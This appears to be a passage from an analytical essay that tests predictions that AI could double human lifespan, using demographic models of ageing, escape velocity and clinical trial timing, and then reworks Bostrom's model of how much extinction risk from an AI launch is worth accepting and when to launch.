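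Economics from the Top Down instead estimates an upper limit for life expectancy. It starts with the age at which people become more likely than not to die within a year, which was about 106 in the US in 2021. That age rises as countries become healthier, but more slowly than life expectancy does, and the two would meet at 117, the estimated limit. This is a rough extrapolation from the small number of very old people. It also assumes that people will keep ageing as they do now, so it can't rule out that a treatment for ageing could raise the limit.

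The two sides therefore disagree about whether average lifespans will stay in the 80s or pass 100 by the end of the century, but neither finds a trend that leads to 150.

### Medicine that breaks the trend

Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that past medicine dealt with the symptoms of ageing, while some companies are now trying to treat its causes, so the trend Olshansky relies on is little guide to what the new treatments could do. Ottsjo's *Here we go again* goes further and denies that Olshansky's study has any evidence for its title. That is too harsh, since slowing gains in life expectancy are evidence about what existing medicine can do. Olshansky also makes an exception for medicine that slows ageing, so he and his critics mainly disagree about how likely such medicine is. Fight Aging! concedes that none of the new treatments has reached patients on a large scale.

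In a footnote, Amodei acknowledges the "obvious biological differences" between curing diseases and slowing ageing, but argues that smooth trends always consist of very different parts, so human scientists would probably have found a way to continue this one. History partly supports this, since life expectancy in the longest-lived country kept rising at the same pace while the source of the gains moved from childhood infections to diseases of old age, a shift few people could have predicted in 1900. But this is a reason to expect the linear trend to continue, which would not bring life expectancy to 150 this century.

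His evidence from biology is more relevant. He writes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% with few ill effects. If a drug raised the average human lifespan by the same percentage, Americans would live to between 99 and 119 on average. Even that extraordinary success would be only a quarter to a half of the increase he predicts. Two such drugs might come close to doubling lifespan if their effects multiplied, but they might just as well act on the same process and add little to each other.

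The effect also probably wouldn't carry over to people in full. Rats live only two or three years, and humans already live unusually long for mammals of their size, so evolution may have given people some of the protection these drugs provide. Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that most results from animals don't translate to people.

Amodei also points out that some turtles live for 200 years, and concludes that humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. This is a good answer to the view that ageing follows from the laws of nature, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton came close to holding. He argued that deterioration is inevitable in every species, and that even centuries of draconian eugenics might raise the human lifespan only from 70 to 75. Vaupel and colleagues report that later research has refuted his claim of inevitability, both in theory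 and by observation. But turtles evolved their long lives over millions of years, so their example doesn't show that a drug could make an adult human live that long.

The essay's strongest argument is about research in general. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI systems could look for them at the same time.

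This makes a large acceleration of biology plausible, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular result, because nobody knows how many more discoveries a lifespan of 150 would require. With a tenfold speed-up, the work would take 5 years if it would otherwise have taken 50, but 50 years if it would otherwise have taken 500.

### How long it would take to find out

Amodei's essay lists five limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity that no one can untangle, constraints from human institutions, and the laws of physics. He thinks AI will gradually find ways around some of them. But he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

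All but the last of these limits are especially severe for ageing. Transformer explains that AI could predict protein shapes because scientists had already built a large, clean database of them, but that no such database exists for diseases that develop over decades. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers can't practically measure primate lifespans on a large scale.

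Testing in people takes longer still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process. OpenAI gives a similar average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials. At that speed, even if trials of a treatment for ageing began on the day powerful AI arrived, they would take up most of the 5 to 10 years and leave no time for a second attempt.

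Amodei expects better drugs to get through clinical trials faster. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in 9 months, and he thinks other drugs could take about a year each. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he worried that AI would produce so many drugs that the approval process would get "jammed up".

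Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Tests in rats predict unusually well which drugs will work against it, so 84% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people and take three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone. They cost between $500 million and $1 billion each, and only two drugs are now in late-stage development. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of this problem.

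How extreme it is depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a drug makes people age half as fast, which under the Gompertz law would raise life expectancy to about 145 for someone who took it from birth. Researchers give it to 70-year-olds, who have a 2% chance of dying in the first year. At first the drug makes no difference, because the treated and untreated groups are both still biologically 70. The next table shows how many people an illustrative trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference in deaths.

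| Length of trial | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 4.1% | 315,000 |
| 5 years | 12.0% | 10.7% | 18,000 |
| 10 years | 28.4% | 22.6% | 1,800 |

A five-year trial would be slightly larger than the biggest osteoporosis trials, so it would be feasible but expensive. People aged 85 die about four times as often, so a trial in that age group would need only 5,000 people. A one-year trial would not be feasible, however well the drug works.

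A treatment that made people biologically 20 years younger would be much easier to test. Over two years, 0.7% of treated 70-year-olds would die, compared with 4.3% of untreated ones, and a trial would need fewer than 600 people. Amodei is therefore right that very effective treatments can be tested quickly, but this applies to reversing ageing, and his essay describes slowing it. The COVID vaccines could be tested quickly for a similar reason. Unvaccinated people caught the disease within weeks during the pandemic, so the benefit soon became visible.

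Researchers could avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner than the death rate. Amodei guesses that the field's most important need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing, which are biological measurements of how fast a person is ageing. He says they must be hard to game, since a drug might improve a blood test without making anyone live longer. In his 2026 essay, he asks regulators to set standards in advance for accepting such measures, and for accepting computer simulations that could replace some experiments.

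Surrogate endpoints have worked well elsewhere. According to Teslo, US regulators accept them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of approvals for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. But getting regulators to accept bone density as a measure for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay to combine them.

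A biomarker of ageing would be harder to validate. AI could quickly search stored blood samples from old studies for measurements that predict death. But to show that changing a measurement also postpones death, researchers need people who have taken a drug and been followed for years. Transformer points out that AI could help validate biomarkers that speed up trials, but the data for this have to come from trials run at the present speed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) likewise warns that a model's prediction isn't evidence that a drug will help patients.

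Regulators could approve a treatment based on a biomarker before anyone knew how much longer people would live. Amodei concedes in another footnote that humanity might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without knowing it. A 60-year-old who took the first successful treatment in 2035, for example, would not turn 150 until 2125.

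## Escape velocity: slowing, stopping and reversing ageing

To live to 150, a 60-year-old who takes a treatment for ageing in 2035 only needs it to keep them alive until a better one arrives, which then has to last until the next. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey used this idea to argue that some people could live for a thousand years. He defined "actuarial escape velocity" as the speed at which death rates must fall for people's remaining life expectancy to grow as they get older. Most people now call it longevity escape velocity.

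The idea has since attracted funding and predictions of when it might be achieved. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) names Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman as funders of anti-ageing research. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that humanity could reach escape velocity around 2032 with the help of AI, according to Ynetnews and Business Today (2026). The immunologist Derya Unutmaz is similarly optimistic in FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*.

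Ynetnews describes escape velocity as gaining at least one extra year of healthy life for every year that passes. Only just reaching this speed would not end death from old age, because about 60% of today's 80-year-olds would still die within 20 years.

### When remaining life expectancy stops falling

For a group of people born in the same year, let h be the death rate at age x and e the remaining life expectancy. As the group gets older, e changes at a speed of

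de/dx = h·e − 1.

The −1 is the year that has just passed. The h·e comes from the people who die during that year. Including them lowers the group's average, so the average for the survivors is higher. The next table checks the formula against the 2024 US life table from Arias and colleagues, with death rates estimated from the number of survivors at nearby ages.

| Age | Death rate (h) | Years left (e) | h·e − 1 | Yearly change in the life table |
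|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 40 | 0.21% | 41.0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 60 | 0.84% | 23.6 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 80 | 4.5% | 9.4 | −0.57 | −0.58 |

Remaining life expectancy, e, stops falling when h·e = 1, where h is the person's current death rate. At that point e = 1/h, which is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate never changes. The decline therefore stops when a person's future death rates are, on balance, no higher than their present one.

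Under the Gompertz law, ageing multiplies a person's death rate by exp(0.095) each year. To cancel this, medicine has to lower the death rate at every age by 9.1% a year (1 − exp(−0.095)), which de Grey rounds to 10%. According to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the American death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell by an average of 1.00% a year between 1900 and 2024. Kurzweil's date would require this decline to become about nine times as fast within six years.

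Official forecasters expect life expectancy to rise far more slowly than escape velocity would require. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) projects that American period life expectancy will rise from 78.9 years in 2026 to 85.3 in 2100, or about one month per year. The projection extends past trends, so it can't show what a new kind of medicine might do, but it shows how far escape velocity would depart from those trends.

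The next table shows an illustrative calculation for a 60-year-old with a death rate of 0.84%, using the Gompertz law and assuming that medical progress continues at the same speed forever.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Average years left at 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 2% | 26 |
| 5% | 35 |
| 8% | 63 |
| 9.1% | 119 |

Most of the added years come only as progress nears the threshold. Progress at five times the historical speed adds only 13 years, while the last step, from 8% to 9.1%, adds 56.

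If death rates fall by 10% a year, which is above the threshold, a person's death rate shrinks towards zero. The formula then implies that about 45% of people who are 60 when the decline begins never die. The share is 1.3% for those who are 80 and roughly one in a million for those who are 90. Accidents and violence would prevent literal immortality, but the steep drop between 80 and 90 helps to explain de Grey's best-known claim that, with a sustained 10% decline, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5–10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

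Just reaching escape velocity would add far fewer years than reversing ageing. In Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005), Smigrodzki, who researched mitochondrial repair, points out that a 50-year-old at exactly escape velocity would keep the death rate of a 50-year-old indefinitely. At current American rates, that means about 260 more years on average, not thousands. De Grey replied that the analysis was "quite correct", but he expected people who survived until the first treatments to do better, regaining the death rate of young adults within a few decades.

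### Three different treatments

Medicine might slow, stop or reverse ageing, and predictions about escape velocity often don't distinguish between the three. Slowing ageing would make the death rate climb less steeply with age, stopping it would keep the death rate where it is, and reversing it would return the death rate to an earlier level.

The next table compares these treatments using the 2024 US life table. The half-speed column assumes that a person's body ages six months each year. The last two columns show a single rejuvenation, after which the person ages normally, and repeated rejuvenation, which keeps the person biologically 20.

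| Age now | Years left now | Ageing at half speed | Ageing stopped | Made biologically 20 once | Kept biologically 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 68 | 470 | 60 | 1,400 |
| 60 | 24 | 36 | 120 | 60 | 1,400 |
| 80 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 60 | 1,400 |

The best treatment depends on the patient's age. A 40-year-old would gain far more from stopping ageing than from a single rejuvenation, because their death rate is already low. An 80-year-old would gain far more from the rejuvenation, and slowing ageing would hardly help the very old.

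The figures for stopping ageing also differ by sex. At the Social Security Administration's death rates for 2023, a man who stopped ageing at 60 could expect to live 88 more years and a woman 144, but if they stopped at 80, they could expect only 17 and 24. To give 80-year-olds the death rate of 20-year-olds of the same sex, medicine would have to cut the rate 45-fold for men and 93-fold for women.

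Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on repeated rejuvenation, so even strong evidence that a drug slows ageing wouldn't support that figure for people who are already old.

Of the three, slowing ageing is the most studied in animals. According to *The new biology of ageing*, a treatment can lengthen life by lowering the starting level of the death rate, the speed at which it rises, or both, and slower ageing should lower the speed. Keeping fruit flies cold slows the rise without changing the starting level. Jones's halving of the death rate instead lowers the whole curve and leaves people ageing as fast as before.

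Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013), in *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, estimated how a modest slowdown in ageing would affect Americans. They used a computer model that follows individuals from age 51 and predicts their illnesses, disabilities and deaths. In their main scenario, the slope of the death rate curve, excluding external risks such as injuries and smoking, falls by 20% by 2050. To represent this, they reduced the risks of death, chronic disease and disability by 1.25% for each year of age above 50, phasing in the change between 2010 and 2030. They compared this scenario with a 25% cut in new cases of cancer or heart disease.

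| Scenario | Years left at 51, in 2030 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No change in research priorities | 35.8 | – |
| 25% fewer new cases of heart disease | 36.6 | 0.8 |
| 25% fewer new cases of cancer | 36.9 | 1.1 |
| Slower ageing | 38.0 | 2.2 |

Slower ageing adds more than either of the other changes because it delays all the major diseases at once, so a person who avoids cancer is also less likely to have a heart attack. A Gompertz curve gives larger gains than the simulation for the same 20% cut in slope, about 5 years from the age of 50 and 17 from birth. The simulation phases in the change and tracks illnesses as well as deaths, so the two methods needn't agree. Both still give gains of years or decades.

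Even a gain of this size could be valuable. Goldman and colleagues put the benefit at $7.1 trillion over fifty years. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, likewise find that treatments for ageing could be worth more than eradicating individual diseases. They estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion.

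### Repeated partial repair

Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an excerpt from de Grey's 2007 book *Ending Aging*, explains how imperfect treatments could be enough. De Grey thinks of ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues. He expects the first therapies to repair only some of this damage, and doesn't expect them to keep anyone biologically 20.

In his example, a therapy makes 60-year-olds biologically 40. They reach a biological age of 60 again when they are about 80, but the same therapy now helps them less, because more of their damage is of the kind it can't repair. His numbers imply that about a third of all damage is repairable. At 80, these people have 80 years' worth of the stubborn kind but only 20 years' worth of the other, so their biological age is

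⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60.

Repeating the therapy removes only the second term, which is less than 7 years (de Grey says ten). Even people who had the therapy continuously from then on would have a biological age equal to two-thirds of their real age. They would reach a biological age of 79 at about 118, roughly 40 years later than people do now. This fits de Grey's estimate that such therapies would add 30–50 years if nobody improved them.

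To hold biological age constant, researchers have to shrink the unrepairable share of damage at the same percentage rate as their patients' age grows. In this simple version, the share must fall by 1/x a year for someone aged x, so the required rate of progress slows as people get older. At 60 the rate is 1.7% a year, which halves the share in about 42 years. At 120 it is 0.8% a year, which halves the share in about 83 years.

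De Grey reports almost the same result from a more detailed simulation he developed with the programmer Chris Phoenix. The therapies would have to improve enough to halve the damage they can't repair, about every 40 years at first and less often later.

The full study is *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (Phoenix and de Grey, 2007). Phoenix and de Grey assume that ageing comes mainly from side effects of the body's own chemistry, which accumulate and interact. Their model closely reproduces the ages at which people die in populations with few deaths from other causes. They then simulate treatments that repair damage, and conclude that a plausible rate of progress could extend life indefinitely once the treatments pass a threshold of effectiveness.

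Reproducing today's ages at death is a weak test of that conclusion, because the Gompertz law, which has only two parameters and no theory of damage, also fits them fairly well. The data include nobody whose damage doctors have repaired, so they can't show whether repair would lower the death rate as the model predicts. The simulation shows that escape velocity is a coherent idea and doesn't require perfect medicine, but it assumes a first generation of therapies that works, and nobody has yet produced one.

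Newer models make more testable predictions. *Foundations of Gerophysics* describes one by Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute of Science, in which damage builds up ever faster with age while the body's capacity to remove it reaches a limit. The model reproduces both the exponential rise in death rates and the slowing of that rise late in life. It also predicts that treatments reducing damage production will stretch the whole survival curve, while those improving damage removal will make the curve steeper.

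### What life expectancy statistics would show

Bye and colleagues put the life expectancy of Americans born in 2026 at 78.9 years on the period measure and 84.3 on the cohort measure. After a breakthrough, these two standard measures could differ by centuries.

Suppose that in 2035 everybody becomes biologically 20 and the annual death rate drops to 0.07% at every age. Period life expectancy for that year would be about 1,430 years, because the calculation applies 2035's death rates to all future years. The figure would be correct by definition, even though nobody had yet lived past 122.

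Cohort life expectancy would depend on whether the death rate stayed that low. About 93% of the 1,430 years lie more than a century in the future. If the treatment later stopped working, perhaps because a war destroyed the industry that made it, people would start ageing again from a biological age of 20. The next table shows how long they would live on average after the breakthrough.

| Treatment works for | Period life expectancy in 2035 | Average years actually lived after 2035 |
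|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,430 | 150 |
| 300 years | 1,430 | 320 |
| 1,000 years | 1,430 | 750 |
| Forever | 1,430 | 1,430 |

If medicine slowed or stopped ageing instead, period life expectancy would reflect the gain too late. Suppose everyone started ageing at half speed in 2035. A child born that year could expect to live to about 145, but death rates would hardly change that year because a 70-year-old would still have the body of a 70-year-old. By 2045, people would be biologically five years younger than their age, and period life expectancy would have risen by about five years.

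Stopping ageing would move the death rate curve to the right by one year every year, so period life expectancy would rise by one year per year, which is the popular definition of escape velocity. The statistics would look the same whether people stopped ageing at 40, with about 470 years left, or at 80, with 22. For someone who stopped ageing at 60, period remaining life expectancy would stay at 23.6 years for as long as the treatment worked, although they would actually live another 120 years on average.

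### Deaths during a ten-year rollout

Bostrom's simple rule assumes that everyone gets the treatment at launch. Suppose instead that the rollout takes ten years, with the same number of people starting treatment each year, in random order. The average wait would be five years, so about as many people would die waiting as now die in five years. That is roughly 310 million people, or nearly 4% of everyone alive today. If nobody received treatment until the tenth year, about 620 million would die waiting.

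The average hides a large difference between age groups. The next table gives the chance of dying before treatment at 2024 US death rates.

| Age at launch | Treatment at a random time within ten years | Treatment after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% |
| 80 | 27% | 56% |
| 90 | 56% | 92% |

The order of treatment matters even more than the ten years. In a stationary population with US death rates, about 6% of people would die waiting if the order were random. Treating the oldest first would lower this to 1.5%, while treating the youngest first would raise it to about 10%. If the treatment were sold to the highest bidder, the share would probably fall between these extremes, since rich people are often older but aren't the oldest or the sickest.

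If a treatment reverses ageing completely, the only harm in waiting for it is the risk of dying first. If 4% of people died while waiting, Bostrom's average would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,350. If the treatment only stops ageing, everyone who waits also loses part of the benefit. An 80-year-old treated immediately would live another 22 years on average, but one who survived a five-year wait would live only about 13 years past 85.

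### Evidence in animals and people

In 2004, de Grey thought that tripling the remaining lifespan of mice would convince the public that escape velocity was coming. The mice would have to come from a long-lived strain and already be two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan. He thought scientists would probably achieve this within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. For people, he expected it to take at least 25 years and possibly 100.

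More than twenty years later, his foundation has tried to reach the mouse milestone. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the first study a "qualified win". The researchers gave mice rapamycin, a drug that alters metabolism, together with treatments that repair damage, and the combination increased average lifespan. More of the mice survived into old age and then died within a shorter period, but the oldest didn't live radically longer.

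This is progress, but it doesn't look like slower ageing by the standard test, because the death rate must have climbed more steeply at the end. In Alon's model, a steeper survival curve could mean the treatments helped the body remove damage. The mice still fell well short of de Grey's target. Even a complete success would have tested only the first step of his argument, since a mouse doesn't live long enough for scientists to develop a second generation of therapies.

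Partial reprogramming is a more direct attempt at reversal. Scientists briefly switch on genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, then switch them off before the cell loses its identity. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that this kind of technology has extended the remaining lifespan of aged animals. In January 2026, US regulators cleared the company Life Biosciences to start a first human trial, in which doctors inject three of these genes into the eyes of patients with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The trial is an early one and mainly tests safety. If the patients' sight improved, that would be evidence that old human cells can regain lost functions, but it wouldn't show that a whole person had become younger or less likely to die.

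To measure ageing across the whole body, researchers often use ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from blood tests or from chemical tags on their DNA. Many clocks rely on measurements that change with age, whether or not those changes cause harm. For example, a clock based on grey hair would predict people's ages fairly well, but dyeing someone's hair would lower its estimate by decades without slowing their ageing.

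Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In the CALERIE trial, 220 healthy adults either cut their calories for two years or ate as usual. One DNA clock, which measures the pace of ageing, showed a slowdown of 2–3% in the group that ate less, while two others showed no clear effect. Without data on deaths, researchers could not tell which clock was right.

A stricter test uses the Gompertz law. If a treatment really makes 70-year-olds ten years younger, their death rate should fall by 1 − exp(−0.95), or about 61%, which no treatment has yet achieved in people.

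## How each demographic assumption changes the acceptable risk and the launch date

Nobody knows yet whether AI will slow, stop or reverse ageing, so anyone who weighs its risks against longer lives has to assume a lifespan. The acceptable risk depends heavily on whether people would have 60 or 200 years left, but hardly at all on whether they would have 1,400 or 10,000. How long to wait before launching depends more on the death rate before AI than on the lifespan after it.

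### The acceptable risk for each lifespan

Under Bostrom's go/no-go rule, any risk below 1 − L0/L1 is acceptable, where L0 is the average number of years people have left without AI and L1 is the average after a successful launch. The next table starts from his baseline of 40 years. Most of the other rows change one input, and two combine changes. The calculations are illustrative and use constant death rates.

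| | 60 years left after AI | 200 years | 1,400 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year baseline | 33% | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 50-year baseline | 17% | 75% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 36% | 44% | 45% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 26% | 70% | 93% | 98% |
| Discounting and diminishing value | 11% | 28% | 35% | 36% |
| Only 10% of people get the treatment | 5% | 29% | 77% | 96% |
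| Only 1% of people get the treatment | 0.5% | 4% | 25% | 71% |
| 10% get the treatment, 3% discount rate | 2% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

In the top row, an increase from 60 to 200 years raises the threshold by 47 percentage points, while an increase from 1,400 to 10,000 years raises it by less than 3. The exact death rate of healthy 20-year-olds therefore makes little difference. Across Bostrom's range of 0.05–0.08% a year, the threshold varies only from 96.8% to 98%.

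Small gains are much more sensitive. Ending the main diseases would probably add five to ten years, which gives thresholds of 11% to 20% with a 40-year baseline. A baseline of 50 years, which allows for ordinary medical progress, halves the threshold in the first column and hardly changes the other three. (Jones's thresholds of 26.5% and 29.0% aren't comparable with the top row, because his model discounts later years and also counts wealth.)

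### Discounting

At a constant death rate m and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ) undiscounted years. The threshold becomes

1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ).

A 3% discount rate reduces Bostrom's 40 years to 18.2 and his 1,400 to 32.6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. A lifespan of 10,000 years, discounted to 33.2, raises that only to 45%. Even people who never died would accept no more than 45.5%.

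The threshold for 1,400 years is 61% at Bostrom's low discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at his high rate of 5%. The choice between those rates therefore matters far more than whether people would live 1,000 years or 10,000. At a 3% rate, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. Bostrom intends the discount rate to reflect only impatience, since the model already accounts separately for the chance of dying first. People may well be that impatient, but we can't determine this from life tables.

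Discounting also makes the shape of the survival curve matter. The average person alive today has about 45 years left at current death rates. Those years are worth about 22 at a 3% discount rate if we follow each age group of the world's population through approximate current death rates. This lowers the threshold for 1,400 years from 44% to about 32%. The higher average explains only a small part of the drop, since a constant death rate with the same average would give 41%. The rest occurs because a constant death rate puts too many of people's years in the distant future, where discounting makes them almost worthless.

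### Diminishing value of extra years

People may also value extra years less the more they already have, even if they aren't impatient. Bostrom represents this with a parameter of 0.26, which makes a life of x years worth x^0.74. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth 35^0.74 = 13.9 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. The threshold falls from 97% to 1 − 1/13.9, or 93%.

The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates are usually between 0.65 and 0.85. Across that range, the undiscounted threshold runs from 90% to 95%. But these estimates come from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody has much experience choosing between lifespans of several centuries.

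A coin flip helps show how cautious 0.26 is. Suppose a person with 40 years left is offered a flip in which tails kills them at once and heads raises their remaining life. With an exponent of 0.74 (1 − 0.26), they should accept if heads gives them at least 102 years in total. Many people would probably refuse that, so 0.26 seems only mildly cautious. Someone who would refuse even for 200 years must have an exponent below 0.43, and would accept at most a 78% risk of death for 1,400 years.

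Bostrom also tries a formula that puts a ceiling on the total value of a life, though he applies it only to discounted years. If the formula is applied to undiscounted years instead, the threshold for 1,400 years is 85%. The value of that many years is already so close to the ceiling that a longer lifespan would not raise the threshold noticeably. He finds that the version without a ceiling usually fits people's choices better.

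With a 3% discount rate, the parameter of 0.26 gives a threshold of 1 − (18.2/32.6)^0.74, or 35%. The parameter lowers the threshold by nine percentage points, compared with four without discounting. The 97% in the top row is therefore far too high for anyone who discounts, whatever happens to ageing.

### Who gets the treatment and whether it works

The top row also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a share s does and everyone else keeps their 40 years, the average after a successful launch is

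L1 = 1,400·s + 40·(1 − s).

If 10% of people benefit from advanced AI, the average remaining life expectancy is 176 years, compared with 40 without it, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. If 1% benefit, the average is 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk is 25%. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires benefit, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 78,000.

The same calculation applies if AI might be safe but fail to extend lives. Someone who thinks a successful launch has a 10% chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of adding nothing should also expect an average of 176 years, so their threshold is also 77%. Very long lives can justify a high risk even if they are unlikely, because a 10% chance of 1,360 extra years adds 136 years to the average.

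Discounting removes most of that effect. At a 3% discount rate, a successful treatment makes a person's remaining life worth only 1.8 times as much, so a 10% chance of success adds 8% to the average value and justifies a risk of about 7%. A 1% chance justifies a risk of less than 1%. People who discount the future and doubt that AI will reverse ageing should therefore accept only a small risk, at least for the sake of living longer.

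Unequal access and uncertain success give the same average, but they distribute the risk differently. Everyone takes the same gamble if nobody knows whether the treatment will work. But if only a tenth of people will get it, and they are known in advance, the other nine-tenths face the risk of extinction without gaining anything. They should reject any risk, even though the acceptable risk calculated from the average is 77%.

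### How the launch rule works

So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's timing model adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In the model, the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p and falls at a constant rate r. A reduction of 10% a year means r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Let V be the value of a person's life after a successful launch, which is 1/(m1 + ρ). Now suppose everyone waits for one more short period, dt. They live through it, which is worth dt. The chance of a successful launch also rises by r·p·dt, which is worth r·p·V·dt. But some people die in the meantime, and discounting reduces the value of a later launch for the others. Together these losses come to (m0 + ρ)·(1 − p)·V·dt. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

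1 + r·p·V > (m0 + ρ)·(1 − p)·V.

Dividing by V and solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

If the initial risk p0 is above p*, the best wait is ln(p0/p*)/r years. Otherwise, launching immediately is best under the model. When safety work makes no progress, r is zero and the formula reduces to the discounted go/no-go threshold.

Take an initial risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting. With 1,400 years of life after AI, the formula gives

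p* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6%,

and the risk falls to that level in about 8 months. With 200 years, p* is 15.3% and the wait is 2.5 years. With 10,000 years it is 5 months, and if people never died at all it would still be nearly 5 months. With 60 years, however, the wait is almost 11 years, because people have less to lose by missing the treatment.

Poor access has a similar effect. The wait would rise from 8 months to 2.8 years if only 10% of people got the 1,400 years, and to about 13 years if only 1% did.

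### Why the baseline death rate matters more

Bostrom's baseline annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76% that his own count of daily deaths implies. Using 0.76% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk, p*, from 18.6% to 6.1% and lengthens the wait before launch from 8 months to about 11 years.

In the first year of waiting, safety work reduces the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves 2% of people on average. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2% of people. The two effects almost cancel, which is why he finds that only a few months' wait is worthwhile. At the actual death rate, waiting loses only 0.6%, so it saves more than three times as many people as it loses.

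A constant death rate of 2.5% is too high for the coming decade, while 0.76% is correct today but will become too low as the people now alive get older. Their death rate over the decade will therefore lie between the two, and the best wait will lie between the waits calculated from each rate.

Here, m0 in the formula has to be the death rate at each date among people alive today. The estimates in the next table come from applying approximate current death rates to the world's age groups as they get older.

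| Years from now | Death rate of people alive today | Risk at which to stop waiting | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76% | 6.1% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 0.85% | 6.8% | 11.8% |
| 9 | 0.93% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.95% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

The values in the last two columns cross after a little over nine years. For an older population, a stationary one with US death rates, they cross after about six years.

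The correction sometimes matters less than this, as the next table shows. Unless stated otherwise, the table's figures are based on 1,400 years of life after AI, 20% initial risk, 10% yearly safety progress and no discounting.

| What changes | Best wait, constant 2.5% death rate | Best wait, world's actual ages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 9 years |
| 10,000 years after AI | 5 months | 9 years |
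| 200 years after AI | 2.5 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after AI is twice as good | None | 2 years |
| Initial risk of 5% | None | None |
| Initial risk of 50% | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| Safety progress of 50% a year | 2.6 years | 4 years |

The difference is small when the initial risk is low, because waiting gains little, and when safety work is fast, because the wait is short anyway. It also shrinks if AI makes life much better as well as longer, because waiting then deprives everyone of part of that better life, including people in no danger of dying soon. Discounting normally delays a launch by reducing the value of distant centuries, but Bostrom points out that it can favor an earlier launch if life after AI is good enough, because impatient people want that life sooner.

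His fuller model lets the speed of safety work change. Progress is fastest, at 70% a year, just after researchers have a complete system to study, and then slows to 25%, to 5% or 10%, and finally to 2%. Each slowdown raises p* because further waiting achieves less, so the best time to launch in the model is often the end of a fast phase. The acceptable risk also depends on the baseline death rate. Once progress slows to 5% a year, the undiscounted rule recommends launching at any risk below 32% if 2.5% of people die each year, but only below 12% if 0.76% do. If an AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the rule would recommend launching it at the higher death rate but not at the lower one.

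The best date also differs greatly between people, so the nine-year answer is a compromise that suits few of them. With the same 20% risk and 10% progress, the rule gives a wait of about 23 years for a 20-year-old American, 14 for a 40-year-old and 6 for a 60-year-old. An 80-year-old should prefer an immediate launch.

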